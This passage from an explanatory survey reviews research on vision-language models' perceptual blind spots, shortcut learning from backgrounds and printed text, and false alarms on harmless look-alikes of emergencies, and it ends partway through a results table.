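
### Pictures that CLIP confuses

In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong and colleagues (2024) searched ImageNet and LAION-Aesthetics for pairs of pictures that people can easily tell apart but that CLIP gives nearly the same embedding. They computed embeddings with one of OpenAI's CLIP models and with DINOv2, a network trained on pictures without any text. They kept pairs whose cosine similarity was above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, and named them *CLIP-blind pairs*.

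The team then looked at such pairs, noted what CLIP had missed, and wrote questions about it, such as whether a dog faces left or right. The resulting test, MMVP, has 150 pairs and 300 questions. As *ESC* (2026) explains, the two pictures in a pair share a question and its answer options, such as "open" and "closed", but have different correct answers.

People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. Models were scored by pair, as in MVP, so guessing gets 25%. Most of the models, including LLaVA-1.5, scored below that. Only GPT-4V and Gemini did better than guessing, and GPT-4V was more than 50 percentage points behind people.

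Tong and colleagues sorted the differences into nine types, including orientation, number, colour and the state of an object. They made a second version of the test for CLIP-type models, which have to match two pictures with two short descriptions. It has 15 pairs of each type. These are the results for five of the ten models they tested:

| Model | Parameters | Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet | Pairs matched correctly |
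|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.4 billion | 75.5% | 19.3% |
| MetaCLIP ViT-H/14 | 1.0 billion | 80.6% | 25.2% |
| SigLIP ViT-SO/14 | 0.9 billion | 82.0% | 37.8% |
| DFN ViT-H/14 | 1.0 billion | 83.4% | 39.3% |
| EVA02 ViT-bigE/14+ | 5.0 billion | 82.0% | 33.3% |

Model size alone explains little of the difference in scores. MetaCLIP and DFN are equally large but score 14 points apart, and the largest model is not the best. Larger models and more data clearly helped with only two of the nine types, colour and state. On state, which can distinguish an open door from one that someone has shut, OpenAI's model matched 3 of 15 pairs and DFN matched 11. On orientation, OpenAI's model matched 2 pairs and DFN matched 3.

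These scores don't show how often CLIP confuses pictures in general, because the team chose pairs on which CLIP made mistakes. The selection also favours DINOv2, which the team used as the standard of comparison. Captions seldom mention which way a dog faces, but the team did not examine the captions that the models had learned from. The failures therefore fit the theory that uninformative captions caused them, but don't prove it.

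### How errors reach chat models

Models such as LLaVA-1.5 process images through a CLIP encoder, so a difference that the encoder loses never reaches the language model. Tong and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP tended to fail on the same types of difference as CLIP. The correlation was above 0.7 for both models, although it is based on only nine types.

An experiment supports the link more directly. The team mixed DINOv2's output into LLaVA's CLIP input in different proportions. More DINOv2 made the model better at MMVP, up to a share of about 75%, but worse at following instructions. Alternating the two encoders' outputs, instead of adding them together, improved the model's vision without making it worse at following instructions.

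Some errors start after the encoder. In *Difficult Task Yes but Simple Task No*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2024) collected 101 pictures, again with the help of CLIP similarity, and asked about the same detail in several ways. GPT-4o answered 60.4% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, but described the detail correctly 84.2% of the time. For three quarters of the yes-or-no questions it got wrong, its description was right, so the information had reached the language model.

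Asking GPT-4o to describe the detail before answering raised its score on the yes-or-no questions to 71.3%. But the correct answer to all of these questions was "no", so some of the errors may reflect a tendency to say yes. The team also chose pictures that GPT-4V had failed on, which makes the errors look more common than they are.

### Newer models and their encoders

The original CLIP models still do badly. *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) reports that one of them matched 12.6% of the pairs in the CLIP version of MMVP and another matched 17.8%.

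*OddGridBench* (2026) measures sensitivity to small visual differences. The best vision-language model tested, Qwen3-VL-32B, scored 68.1%, while people scored 87.5%. A 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL beat several models many times its size.

*HumanSightBench* (2026) tests some of the newest systems. On its questions about recognising things, actions, states and colours, GPT-6 Astra scored 66.7% and Qwen-3.8 Max scored 70.1%, while the slightly older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3%. On the questions about actions and interactions alone, GPT-6 Astra scored 60% and Qwen-3.8 Max scored 90%. All the scores on this group of questions are multiples of ten, which suggests that the group is very small.

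Many of today's models still use CLIP-like encoders such as SigLIP 2. Exceptions include Kimi K3, whose developers trained their own encoder, and Google's Gemma 4 12B, which has no encoder.

In a November 2026 study, Ge and colleagues compared a small model without an encoder to the same model with a fixed SigLIP 2 encoder. They shuffled the patches of each picture to see how much the models relied on their arrangement. On scanned documents, the correct arrangement lowered the loss relative to the shuffled one by 0.70 nats with the encoder and by 0.06 without it. This suggests that a CLIP-like encoder can pass on a lot of fine detail, at least for reading text.

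The advantage shrinks with scale. Gemma 4 12B and two other public model families without encoders gained 0.53 to 0.76 nats from the arrangement, almost as much as recent models with encoders.

Brown and colleagues found that pretrained encoders and encoders trained from scratch performed equally well as long as pretraining took no more than 15% of the total computation. This held for four kinds of pretraining: contrastive matching, training on pictures alone, and two methods of writing captions. Longer pretraining raised the encoder's accuracy on ImageNet but not on questions about pictures.

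Contrastive training thus doesn't have to permanently determine what a model can detect in an image. In LLaVA-1.5, training on questions and answers left the CLIP encoder unchanged, whereas Brown and colleagues kept adjusting theirs during the joint training. But their results are averages over 16 benchmarks, so they could hide differences on look-alike pictures.

### Where real models depart from the theory

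The ideal score is the score a perfect model with unlimited data would give. Lin and colleagues write a real model's score as the ideal score plus an error, which comes from the model's limited size, its training method and the choice of examples. In the fire example, the common caption's scores differ by only 0.105, so errors of 0.06 in opposite directions could reverse their order.

A model can come close to the lowest possible loss without keeping a rare distinction. *A Statistical Theory of Contrastive Learning via Approximate Sufficient Statistics* (2025) proves, for a related method that uses only images, that a model near the minimum has lost little of the information that helps lower the loss, and it cites a similar result for CLIP. But in the collection where fires make up one pair in 10,000, a model that confuses real fires with training burns every time could have a loss only 0.0000036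 nats above the minimum.

Uesaka and colleagues also prove that, with ideal embeddings, a *linear classifier*, which only weighs and adds up the numbers in an embedding, can come close to the best possible classifier. One condition is that pictures receive the captions associated with each label in proportion to how likely that label is. Training burns violate this condition because only 10% of them have a caption that identifies them. A classifier built as in the proof would therefore give a photograph of a training burn only a 10% probability of showing one.

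Real models can also retain more than the theory requires. The contrastive loss acts on a single embedding for the whole picture, but vision-language models usually read hundreds of embeddings, one for each small patch. A detail missing from the whole-picture embedding may therefore survive in the patch embeddings. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) better predicted which encoders would work well in such models when they compared pictures patch by patch instead of by one overall embedding.

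Training on pictures alone avoids the influence of captions. A network like DINOv2 can learn to separate furnished and unfurnished houses even if no caption mentions furniture. It doesn't learn what the difference means, so someone still has to supply correctly labeled examples.

How accurately an encoder sorts pictures into categories only partly predicts how well it works with a language model. Yang and colleagues paired each of 70 encoders with three language models and trained the resulting 210 systems in the same way, keeping the encoders fixed. The ranking of the systems by average score on 11 benchmarks had a correlation of only 0.48 to 0.60 with the ranking by the encoders' sorting accuracy, where 1 would mean the same order. The correlation rose to between 0.82 and 0.90 when the team instead checked whether pictures that the encoder placed close together had captions that the language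 model also placed close together.

Later training can restore distinctions too. *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* reports that one round of further training on COCO captions with CLIP-Refine, an existing method, raised the weaker of the two OpenAI models from 12.6% to 17.0% on MMVP. The gain was only six pairs out of 135, from a single run. COCO captions are more descriptive than alt text, but their writers had no particular reason to mention the details that MMVP tests. For the fires, the most useful additional data would be photographs of training burns, all captioned "fire training exercise". Adding them would raise the information per photograph from 0.036 nats towards the full 0.693.

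## Backgrounds and surroundings as shortcuts

If nearly all the added photographs of training burns show the same training ground, a model can learn to recognise the concrete yard there instead of the missing furniture. The link between the yard and the caption "fire training exercise" is a *spurious correlation*, which means it holds in the training data but not in general. A model that uses such a link instead of the feature that defines the category is taking a *shortcut*.

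Ambiguous captions encourage shortcuts because they do little to make a model learn the defining detail. But shortcuts can help a model predict the labels even when all of them are correct.

### Two cues that disagree

A hypothetical collection has equal numbers of pictures of house fires and of fires on televisions, all correctly labelled. The photographer stood outdoors for 95% of the house fires and indoors for 95% of the television fires, so the background matches the label 95% of the time. The defining detail of a television fire is the edge of a screen around the flames. It is visible in 90% of the television pictures, and something that looks just like it, such as a window frame, appears in 10% of the house-fire pictures. Within each kind of fire, whether the background misleads is independent of whether the screen edge does.

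An ideal classifier weighs each cue by its *log-odds*, the logarithm of the odds that the cue is right:

- background: ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94
- detail: ln(0.90 / 0.10) = 2.20

When the cues agree, it adds the two numbers. When they disagree, it subtracts the smaller from the larger, so the background always wins.

| Background | Detail | Share of pictures | Ideal classifier's answer | Its confidence |
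|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 85.5% | Right | 99.4% |
| Right | Misleading | 9.5% | Right | 67.9% |
| Misleading | Right | 4.5% | Wrong | 67.9% |
| Misleading | Misleading | 0.5% | Wrong | 99.4% |

The classifier is right 95% of the time, the same as one that ignores the detail. Using the detail changes only the classifier's confidence, so measuring accuracy can't show whether a model has learned the detail.

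Suppose the classifier is given only pictures taken in living rooms. Every background is indoors, so it labels every picture "television". If half of the pictures show real fires, it is right 50% of the time and misses every real fire. Using the detail alone would still give the right answer 90% of the time.

### Why networks favour the easier cue

Unlike the ideal classifier, real networks sometimes rely more on the less reliable cue. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) found this in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, using artificial data much like this example. Each input contained two features that predicted a label. The *core* feature was right 90% of the time. The *shortcut* feature was right at most that often, but its stronger signal made it easier for a network to extract.

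When both features were equally reliable, networks relied on the stronger one more than an ideal classifier would. If the shortcut's signal was strong enough, networks relied more on it than on the other feature even when it was less reliable. Deeper networks showed more of this bias. Linear networks showed little, but a single nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce it.

The team then turned the features into pictures of a circle and a square, whose colours predicted the label. ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied too much on the colour of the larger shape, even when it was the less reliable predictor. Hermann and colleagues suggest that this may be why models rely on backgrounds more than objects, which are usually smaller. In the fire example, the edge of the screen may be only a few pixels wide, while the street or living room fills most of the picture. These networks were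 far smaller than CLIP and were trained without captions, so the experiments can't show how strong the effect is in models trained on web pictures.

### Animals in unusual places

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, tested CLIP models on photographs of animals. They took recent pictures from iNaturalist, a site where people record wildlife, removed unclear ones by hand and labelled the background of each. They then had one CLIP model classify the animals into ImageNet's 1,000 categories. They kept an animal if the model's accuracy for it differed by more than five percentage points between backgrounds. Photographs with the background that gave the highest accuracy became the "easy" group, and those with the background that gave the lowest became the "hard" group. The resulting test, CounterAnimal, has 45 kinds of animal, with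 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs.

The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% of those on grass. For vultures, accuracy fell from 87.8% against the sky to 41.8% in trees. For dung beetles, it fell from 56.9% on earth to 17.0% on a human hand. The table gives overall results for some of the models, in per cent:

| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
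| CLIP ViT-B/32 (used to build the test) | LAION-400M | 67.1 | 37.0 | 30.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 73.1 | 52.2 | 20.9 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2 | 53.2 | 20.0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | DFN-2B | 85.0 | 70.6 | 14.4 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2 | 66.3 | 16.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3 | 79.9 | 9.4 |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6 | 77.0 | 10.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet labels | 85.0 | 75.0 | 10.0 |
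| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet labels | 89.1 | 81.5 | 7.7 |

The first row overstates the problem because the team used that model's own mistakes to select the photographs. Other CLIP models still did much worse on the hard group, so they share at least some of the weakness. Larger models had smaller drops. Training ViT-B/16 on five times as much LAION data barely changed the drop, but training on more strictly filtered collections such as DFN-2B and DataComp-1B reduced it considerably.

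On CounterAnimal, models trained on ImageNet's hand-checked labels lost less accuracy than CLIP models of the same design. Earlier tests showed the opposite, but they were built around the mistakes of ImageNet models, while CounterAnimal is built around those of a CLIP model. Because of these opposite biases, neither kind of test can show which training method depends more on backgrounds in general.

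Wang and colleagues also proved that a simplified CLIP model will match captions to backgrounds if the backgrounds take up much of the picture and nearly always go with the same object. To test this on real networks, they trained CLIP models further on pictures in which each of nine kinds of object usually had its own background colour. Models trained with captions that named only the object depended on the colour about as much as an ordinary classifier did. Captions that also named the colour did not reduce this dependence, so describing the background doesn't by itself teach a model to disregard it.

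### Whether the background caused the errors

A drop in accuracy when the background changes doesn't prove that the background misled the model. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi point out in *Concept Regions Matter* that the animal may look different too. A flamingo in the sky is usually flying, and one in water is usually standing.

They developed a method to find which part of a picture CLIP's answer depends on. It groups similar patches, hides one group at a time, and measures how much the match with the chosen label falls. They compared the most important areas with an outline of the animal drawn by another program. If the wrong label depended mainly on areas outside the outline, they counted the error as background-driven. If it depended on the animal, they asked GPT-4o whether the wrong name belonged to something that looks similar, such as a cheetah in place of a jaguar.

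By this measure, backgrounds caused only 6.7% of a CLIP model's errors on CounterAnimal, while 60.4% were confusions between similar animals. The model got 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones wrong, but backgrounds caused nearly the same share of errors in both groups, at 6.23% and 7.26%. Errors caused by backgrounds therefore rose from about 2.0% of the easy photographs to 3.4% of the hard ones, which accounts for only about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point increase in the error rate.

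The method could miss an indirect effect, however. Suppose a model mistakes a polar bear on grass for a brown bear. The wrong name depends on the bear's shape, so the error counts as a confusion between similar animals. But a snowy background might have led the model to the right name. A typical background can therefore raise accuracy even if backgrounds are never the main reason for a wrong answer. For example, Agarwal and colleagues show a photograph of a water ouzel, a river bird, that CLIP named correctly by relying on the water around it.

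A fairer comparison keeps the object and changes only its surroundings. For a test called COVAR, the team took 50 pictures from each of 33 ImageNet categories and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 settings, from beaches to kitchens. CLIP's accuracy fell by an average of 23.8 points across the 33,000 edited pictures, though it hardly changed for some categories and fell by more than 50 points for others. The editing model may have altered some objects or left visible traces, but a drop this large suggests that surroundings matter a good deal, even though only 15.6% of the errors were background-driven.

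That share depends strongly on object size. When the team shrank the objects in these pictures, the same model's background-driven share of errors rose from 15.6% to 33.9%, and its accuracy fell from 52.2% to 25.0%. Other CLIP models followed the same pattern, with shares between 28% and 51% for small objects. We would expect this from the experiment with the circle and the square, and it also matters for thumbnails.

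An appendix to *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) lists CLIP's most common answers for each background. When the background is railway tracks, CLIP tends to answer "locomotive" or "bullet train" whatever object is in front of them. The team thinks this is probably because trains and tracks often appear together in the training data, but they did not count such pictures.

### Larger models and more data

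CounterAnimal changes one misleading cue at a time, but a picture can contain several. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) compares 194 public CLIP-type models on ImageNet and two tests with misleading cues. In CelebA, the models judge whether a celebrity has blond hair, which is associated with being a woman in that dataset. In UrbanCars, they judge whether a car is a city type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a pickup. Each picture combines a car with a city or country background and a city or country object, such as a traffic light or a cow, which gives eight combinations.

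For CelebA and UrbanCars, the team reported a model's accuracy on the combination where it did worst. The table shows how closely the ranking of models by this accuracy (or by plain accuracy on ImageNet) follows their ranking by size or by amount of training data. A value of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| | ImageNet | CelebA, one misleading cue | UrbanCars, two misleading cues |
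|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Number of training pairs | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models are better at naming objects but no more reliable when two cues mislead at once. In 26 comparisons between smaller and larger models with the same design and training data, the larger model did better on ImageNet in 25. On UrbanCars, the results split almost evenly, with an average loss of 4.2 points.

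Sarridis and colleagues suggest that larger models mainly get better at using context. Model size correlated with accuracy much more strongly when the background and the second object both fitted the car (0.52) than when both contradicted it (0.16). For the amount of training data, the two correlations were nearly equal (0.53 and 0.54).

These results contradict CounterAnimal on two points, since Wang and colleagues found that larger models helped and that more data alone did not. Both could be right, because the tests differ. CounterAnimal uses real photographs in which one cue varies, while UrbanCars uses artificial combinations of several cues. The correlations with data size also come from models that differ in other ways, whereas Wang and colleagues kept the encoder fixed when they compared data sizes.

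Both studies agree that careful selection is valuable. On UrbanCars, models trained on the curated collection DFNDR-2B averaged 78.7% on their worst combination, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. The models' designs also differed, which may explain part of this gap.

Dividing images into smaller patches also seems to help. In seven comparisons on UrbanCars where only the patch size varied, increasing patch width from 16 to 32 pixels lowered worst-case accuracy by an average of 6.8 points. Agarwal and colleagues also found fewer background-driven errors with smaller patches. This is likely because smaller patches preserve more of the object's detail, so the model depends less on the rest of the image.

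### Words printed in the picture

The surroundings can also include text. A screenshot from a news programme may show flames with the headline "House fire on Mill Lane" across the bottom. If the alt text repeats the headline, a model can match the image to the alt text by reading the words, without learning anything about the flames.

In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues measured how often captions repeat words written in the picture in LAION-2B, the English part of LAION-5B. They ran text-recognition software on almost two billion pictures and found writing in 54.6% of them. In about 61% of the pictures with writing, at least one word of the caption also appeared in the picture. Across all captions, 15% of the words exactly matched text in the picture, and 30% matched when the team allowed for small recognition errors.

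The CLIP filter probably contributes to this. When the team painted over the writing and recomputed the scores with OpenAI's CLIP, the average fell from 0.336 to 0.297. Painting over randomly chosen areas in the same pictures lowered it only to 0.326, so most of the fall came from the loss of the words. Since LAION kept pairs that scored at least 0.28, some pairs must have passed mainly because the picture contained its own caption.

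Lin and colleagues then trained new CLIP models on different selections of web pairs, which the studies of backgrounds did not do. Their results are therefore the most direct evidence that a pattern in the pairs produces the behaviour. Each selection below has 3 million pairs from LAION-2B, and all the models have the same design.

| Training pairs | Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Random sample | 20.4% |
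| No writing in any picture | 22.8% |
| Writing in every picture | 7.1% |
| Writing in every picture, but no caption word among it | 19.3% |
| Every caption word also printed in the picture | 1.2% |

Captions that repeat the text in an image harmed the models, because a model can then match the image to its caption without learning what the objects look like. Models trained on such pairs became good at spotting words but lost most of their ability to recognise anything else. Text in images did little harm when the captions did not repeat it.

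The ability to read text in pictures is still useful. Training BLIP, a model that can answer questions about pictures, on pictures with writing raised its score on questions about text in pictures from 15.4% to 19.1%, but lowered its score on general questions from 71.1% to 68.9%. Writing can also identify an event. For example, a channel logo in the corner of a picture of a fire is good evidence that the flames are on a screen.

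### Questions that invite the usual answer

The tests so far mostly cover identifying objects. *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, by Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), introduced SpuriVerse, a benchmark for vision-language models that answer in text. It also covers what is happening in a scene. In one example, a person is walking with ski poles and the model answers that the person is skiing. In another, someone holds an umbrella in bright sunshine and the model answers that it is raining. The benchmark includes some look-alikes, such as a mannequin that the model mistakes for a person.

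The team built it in stages:

1. They gave GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions from existing benchmarks and collected the 11,225 that it got wrong.
2. GPT-4o flagged 1,717 of these errors as possible results of a spurious correlation, and human reviewers agreed on 194.
3. For each of the 194, they generated ten pictures with the suspected feature and ten without it. The correct answer was the same for all twenty.
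4. They kept a case if the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more.

This left 124 kinds of correlation, each with one original picture and ten generated ones. The third and fourth steps strengthen the design because they test whether the suspected feature causes errors.

The best of 15 models scored 35.0% on the original pictures, below the 40.7% expected from random guessing. The same models scored between 68% and 85% on ordinary questions from the same sources. GPT-4o scored 17.3%, largely because the questions were selected from ones it had already got wrong, so the other models' scores are more informative. A model that merely failed to understand the picture would score about as well as guessing, so scores below that level suggest that the models tend to choose the same wrong answers.

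Asking a model to reason step by step helped little. Warning it about misleading features and telling it to describe them first raised GPT-4o's score from 16.1% to 41.9% and that of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, from 37.9% to 51.6%.

The team also trained the Qwen model further on generated pictures from some of the 124 kinds and tested it on others. Its score on the original pictures rose from 35.2% to 78.4%. The model seemed to have learned to check the whole scene in general, but its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81.2% to 67.2%. When the team mixed ordinary questions into the training, the model scored 64.8% on the original pictures and 74.5% on ordinary questions. Yang and colleagues conclude that some of models' usual accuracy may come from shortcuts.

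The jump to 78.4% may have another cause. *Unbiased Visual Reasoning with Controlled Visual Inputs* (2025) reports that option B is the correct answer to more than 60% of SpuriVerse's questions, and shuffles the options for that reason. A model trained on the unshuffled questions could have learned to favour B, which would be another shortcut and would also make it less accurate on ordinary questions. The test was also small, with about 25 original pictures in each round.

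The models in the SpuriVerse comparison date from early 2025 or before, but related tests have found similar errors in some later models. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) tested models with pictures edited to contradict what is usually true. GPT-5 answered 15.1% of the counting questions about edited pictures correctly and gave the answer that would normally be right to 84.5%. But it answered 85.1% of the questions about edited industrial pictures correctly. Its scores on the unedited pictures ranged from 60.8% to 97.1% across the five subject areas.

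A model that scores higher on general benchmarks won't necessarily rely less on these shortcuts. *Causal-HalBench* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-VL could be much more susceptible to spurious correlations than older models that it beats on general benchmarks.

Such errors can occur even when the encoder has captured the relevant details. *Seeing or Knowing?* (2026) reconstructed pictures from the activations in the last layer of the language component of three vision-language models. The pictures contained something unusual that was still recognisable in the reconstructions, which mainly lost fine texture. The models had the visual evidence but did not use it, as with the video model tested on speed.

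### The case for web variety

Web data arguably protects models against shortcuts, because variety in the data can make the defining detail the best cue to learn. In the fire example, the background outweighed the detail because it matched the label 95% of the time. If photographers had taken more pictures of televisions through windows and more of house fires from indoors, so that the background matched only 80% of the time, its log-odds would be 1.39. The detail, at 2.20, would then outweigh the background whenever the two disagreed.

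Web pictures appear to be unusually varied. Shirali and Hardt (2024), in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, rebuilt ImageNet from LAION-400M by searching only the captions. They kept a picture if its caption contained the name of a category and was close in meaning to the category's dictionary definition. They dropped pictures with the category's name printed in them, which removes the shortcut that Lin and colleagues describe. The result, LAIONet, has 822,000 pictures in 915 categories.

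In almost two-thirds of the categories, LAIONet's pictures were significantly more varied than ImageNet's, as measured by the CLIP similarity between pictures of the same category. Models trained on ImageNet were 5 to 12 points less accurate on LAIONet, and tended to do worse in categories where LAIONet was more varied. CLIP's accuracy differed by only about 2 points between the two collections, so LAIONet's pictures were not simply harder.

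Shirali and Hardt attribute the difference to how people chose the pictures. ImageNet's makers had workers look at candidate pictures and confirm that each showed the category. Workers agree most readily on typical examples, so a polar bear on snow is more likely to be included than a polar bear half hidden in a zoo. A caption contains far less information than a picture, so a program that selects pictures using only the words "polar bear" cannot favor the typical scene, and its selection stays closer to the full range of pictures that exist.

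Two experiments support this explanation. The first used a later remake of ImageNet, which has three versions that differ in how many workers had to agree on a picture. The version requiring the least agreement resembled LAIONet in its variety, and the one requiring the most was closest to the original ImageNet. The second experiment matched each ImageNet picture, by its original Flickr text, to the LAION picture with the most similar text. The LAION pictures were still more varied in almost 70% of the categories, so the texts alone can't account for ImageNet's uniformity.

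Other research links this variety to better performance. CLIP models lose much less accuracy than ImageNet models on many altered versions of ImageNet, such as sketches. According to Shirali and Hardt, Fang and colleagues in 2022 attributed this to more diverse training images, not to the amount of data, the use of language or the contrastive loss. The link between data size and accuracy on UrbanCars fits this view if larger datasets cover more combinations of objects and surroundings.

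The argument is convincing as a comparison with ImageNet, but the variety of web images has limits. Shirali and Hardt measured variety as a whole, including pose, style and lighting, so a category could vary in all of these and still nearly always have the same background. LAION's selection also depended on the pictures, because its makers dropped image-text pairs with a CLIP similarity below 0.3. If CLIP gives lower scores to polar bears on grass, that filter removes some of the pictures that would weaken the link between polar bears and snow. Shirali and Hardt also cite a 2022 comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, in which the robustness of models varied widely with the web image-text collection used for training.

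Variety helps with look-alike events only if the captions distinguish them. People routinely name LAIONet's categories in captions, but they often leave out the difference between two look-alike events.

### When relying on surroundings is an error

Yang and colleagues describe the correlations in SpuriVerse as possibly relevant but unreliable in general. Umbrellas are evidence of rain, and people with ski poles are usually skiing. A model that ignored such evidence would make more mistakes on ordinary pictures, which may be part of what happened to the Qwen model after its extra training.

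Whether a model should follow the surroundings depends on how reliable each cue is where people use the model. In the fire example, the detail is right 90% of the time, so the background is the better cue wherever it matches the event more often than that. In a thumbnail, the edge of the screen might be right only 60% of the time, and the background would then only need to match more than 60% of the time to be the better cue. Following the background becomes an error when it matches the event less often than it did in the training data, as in the living rooms, or when the model overlooks a more reliable detail.

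A model that has learned both cues can also assign lower confidence to pictures where they disagree. Under training conditions, the cues disagree in 14% of the pictures, and 90% of the ideal classifier's errors fall in that group. A system that passed those pictures to a person would make mistakes on only 0.6% of the rest. A model that has learned only the background can't identify those pictures, because it has no second cue to compare.

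The right decision can also depend on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose that missing a real fire is ten times as bad as a false alarm. An alarm is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a real fire is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. For an indoor picture with no screen edge, the ideal classifier estimates that chance at 32%, so the alarm should sound even though "television" is still the more likely answer. For an indoor picture with a screen edge, the chance is 0.6%, so the alarm should stay off. A model that has learned only the background would assign both pictures a 5% chance and would not trigger the alarm for either.

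## Alarm cameras and harmless look-alikes

In October 2023, fire crews in New York and Seoul responded to apparent fires that were actually fireplace videos playing on screens. People made those mistakes, but alarm cameras increasingly rely on vision-language models, which could make them too. In *Better Safe Than Sorry?*, Choi, Lee and Song (2025) tested whether such models make this kind of mistake, using VERI, which pairs emergencies with harmless look-alikes. In one of its 100 pairs of generated pictures, one picture shows a person who needs resuscitation and the other shows a training session with a mannequin.

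Two researchers wrote the prompts for the image generator. They and a third person then revised each pair, five times or more on average, until all three agreed that the emergency needed help, that the safe scene was plainly harmless and that the two looked alike. Each picture should therefore show enough to tell whether it is an emergency. But the paper gives no scores for people seeing the pictures for the first time, so it is unclear how easily someone who doesn't already know the answer could tell the two scenes apart.

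### False alarms on matched pairs

The team asked 17 models whether the situation in each picture appeared dangerous or safe. The models caught 70% to 100% of the emergencies (their recall), but only 51% to 72% of their "dangerous" answers were right (their precision). The *false positive rate* is the share of safe scenes that a model called dangerous. VERI has equal numbers of both kinds of picture, so this rate follows from the other two figures:

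false positive rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision

| Model | Recall | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 8B | 80% | 72.1% | 31% |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 70% | 62.0% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 90% | 65.2% | 48% |
| InternVL3 14B | 96% | 65.8% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 64.5% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 64.0% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91% | 58.0% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 100% | 51.0% | 96% |

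The paper's text gives lower false positive rates for GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude, between 38% and 42%, but these rates are inconsistent with the precision and recall it reports for the same models.

A model that labelled every picture dangerous would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%. The smallest Qwen model came close to doing that. Choi and colleagues don't report how often a model got both pictures in a pair right, but GPT-4o recognised 98 emergencies and 46 safe scenes, so it must have got both right in 44 to 46 pairs. *GuardianBench* (2026), which tests whether models recognise that an instruction is risky in a particular scene, uses this stricter, pair-based kind of score as its main measure, as MVP does.

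Precision did not consistently rise with model size. It did in the Qwen2.5-VL family, but in the InternVL3 family the mid-sized model had the highest precision and also missed the most emergencies. The test is too small to rank models that are a few points apart. With 100 safe pictures, GPT-4o's 54% has a margin of error of about ten points.

Generated pictures might also contain flaws that confuse models, so the team collected 25 pairs of real photographs and tested four models on them. The precision and recall imply that GPT-4o raised a false alarm on 11 of the 25 safe photographs and Claude on 19. These pairs match less closely than the generated ones, and only one shows a medical emergency, but the models clearly raised false alarms on real photographs too.

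### What the models got wrong

The team classified 88% to 98% of these errors as cases where the model correctly identified the things in the picture but exaggerated the risk, so most were not confusions between look-alike events. The errors included warnings that a child's shirt could cause choking and that a car's mirror could blind a cyclist.

Seven safe scenes fooled all 17 models, mainly because the models misinterpreted what the pictures showed. One scene shows a thunderstorm on a drive-in cinema screen, and another shows a pedestrian looking at a poster of a flood. Others include ketchup that resembles blood, or training mannequins that resemble people in danger.

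Making the models choose between "dangerous" and "safe" probably increased the number of exaggerated risks. A sensible answer to some scenes would be "probably safe, but keep an eye on the child". The models could give a brief reason, but it did not affect the score.

Choi and colleagues suggest two causes for the false alarms but did not test either. Training data may mostly pair dangerous-looking things with real threats, and later safety training may penalise a missed danger more than a false alarm. The first explanation is close to the problem of ambiguous captions.

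Another test found the opposite tendency in some of the same models. *SafetyPairs* (2025) gave GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-VL and others pairs of nearly identical pictures, one safe and one unsafe, and asked them to act as filters. By far the most common error was to call both safe. The models' errors therefore depend on the kind of danger and on the question, and don't show a general tendency to see danger. An imbalance in web data could explain the result on VERI, but that imbalance would have to be reversed for the dangers in SafetyPairs.

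### Fewer false alarms, more missed emergencies

Choi and colleagues also tried telling four models to answer "dangerous" only if the risk was clear and immediate. Precision rose for all four, and recall fell.

They got a similar result by adjusting the *threshold*, the lowest probability of danger at which a system raises an alarm. At the threshold that best balanced precision and recall, InternVL3 8B had a precision of about 78% and a recall of about 63%, or roughly 18 false alarms and 37 misses for every 100 emergencies. Phi-3.5-vision had roughly 24 false alarms and 29 misses. Both models therefore missed more emergencies than they raised false alarms, although the team concludes that false alarms still dominate.

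Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other and doesn't make the model better at telling the pictures apart. Even that trade was unavailable for Qwen2.5-VL 72B, because its probabilities ranked emergencies above safe scenes no more often than chance would, although its plain answers were much better than chance.

### Danger or mere oddity

A model may also raise an alarm because a scene is unusual, even if it is harmless, like a sofa in the middle of a field. A real hazard, such as a saw without a guard, may look normal in a workshop. For *Hazard or Anomaly?*, Indukuri, Eskandari and colleagues (2026) made 610 pictures to separate oddness from danger. They labelled 213 safe, 113 odd, 111 hazardous and 173 both odd and hazardous, and used equal numbers of each in the tests.

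Six models judged hazard separately from oddity. The team gave them plain instructions, four worked examples, or a series of questions to answer step by step. The table shows hazard results for four of the models. Each cell gives recall, then the false positive rate, calculated as for VERI.

| Model | Plain instructions | Worked examples | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
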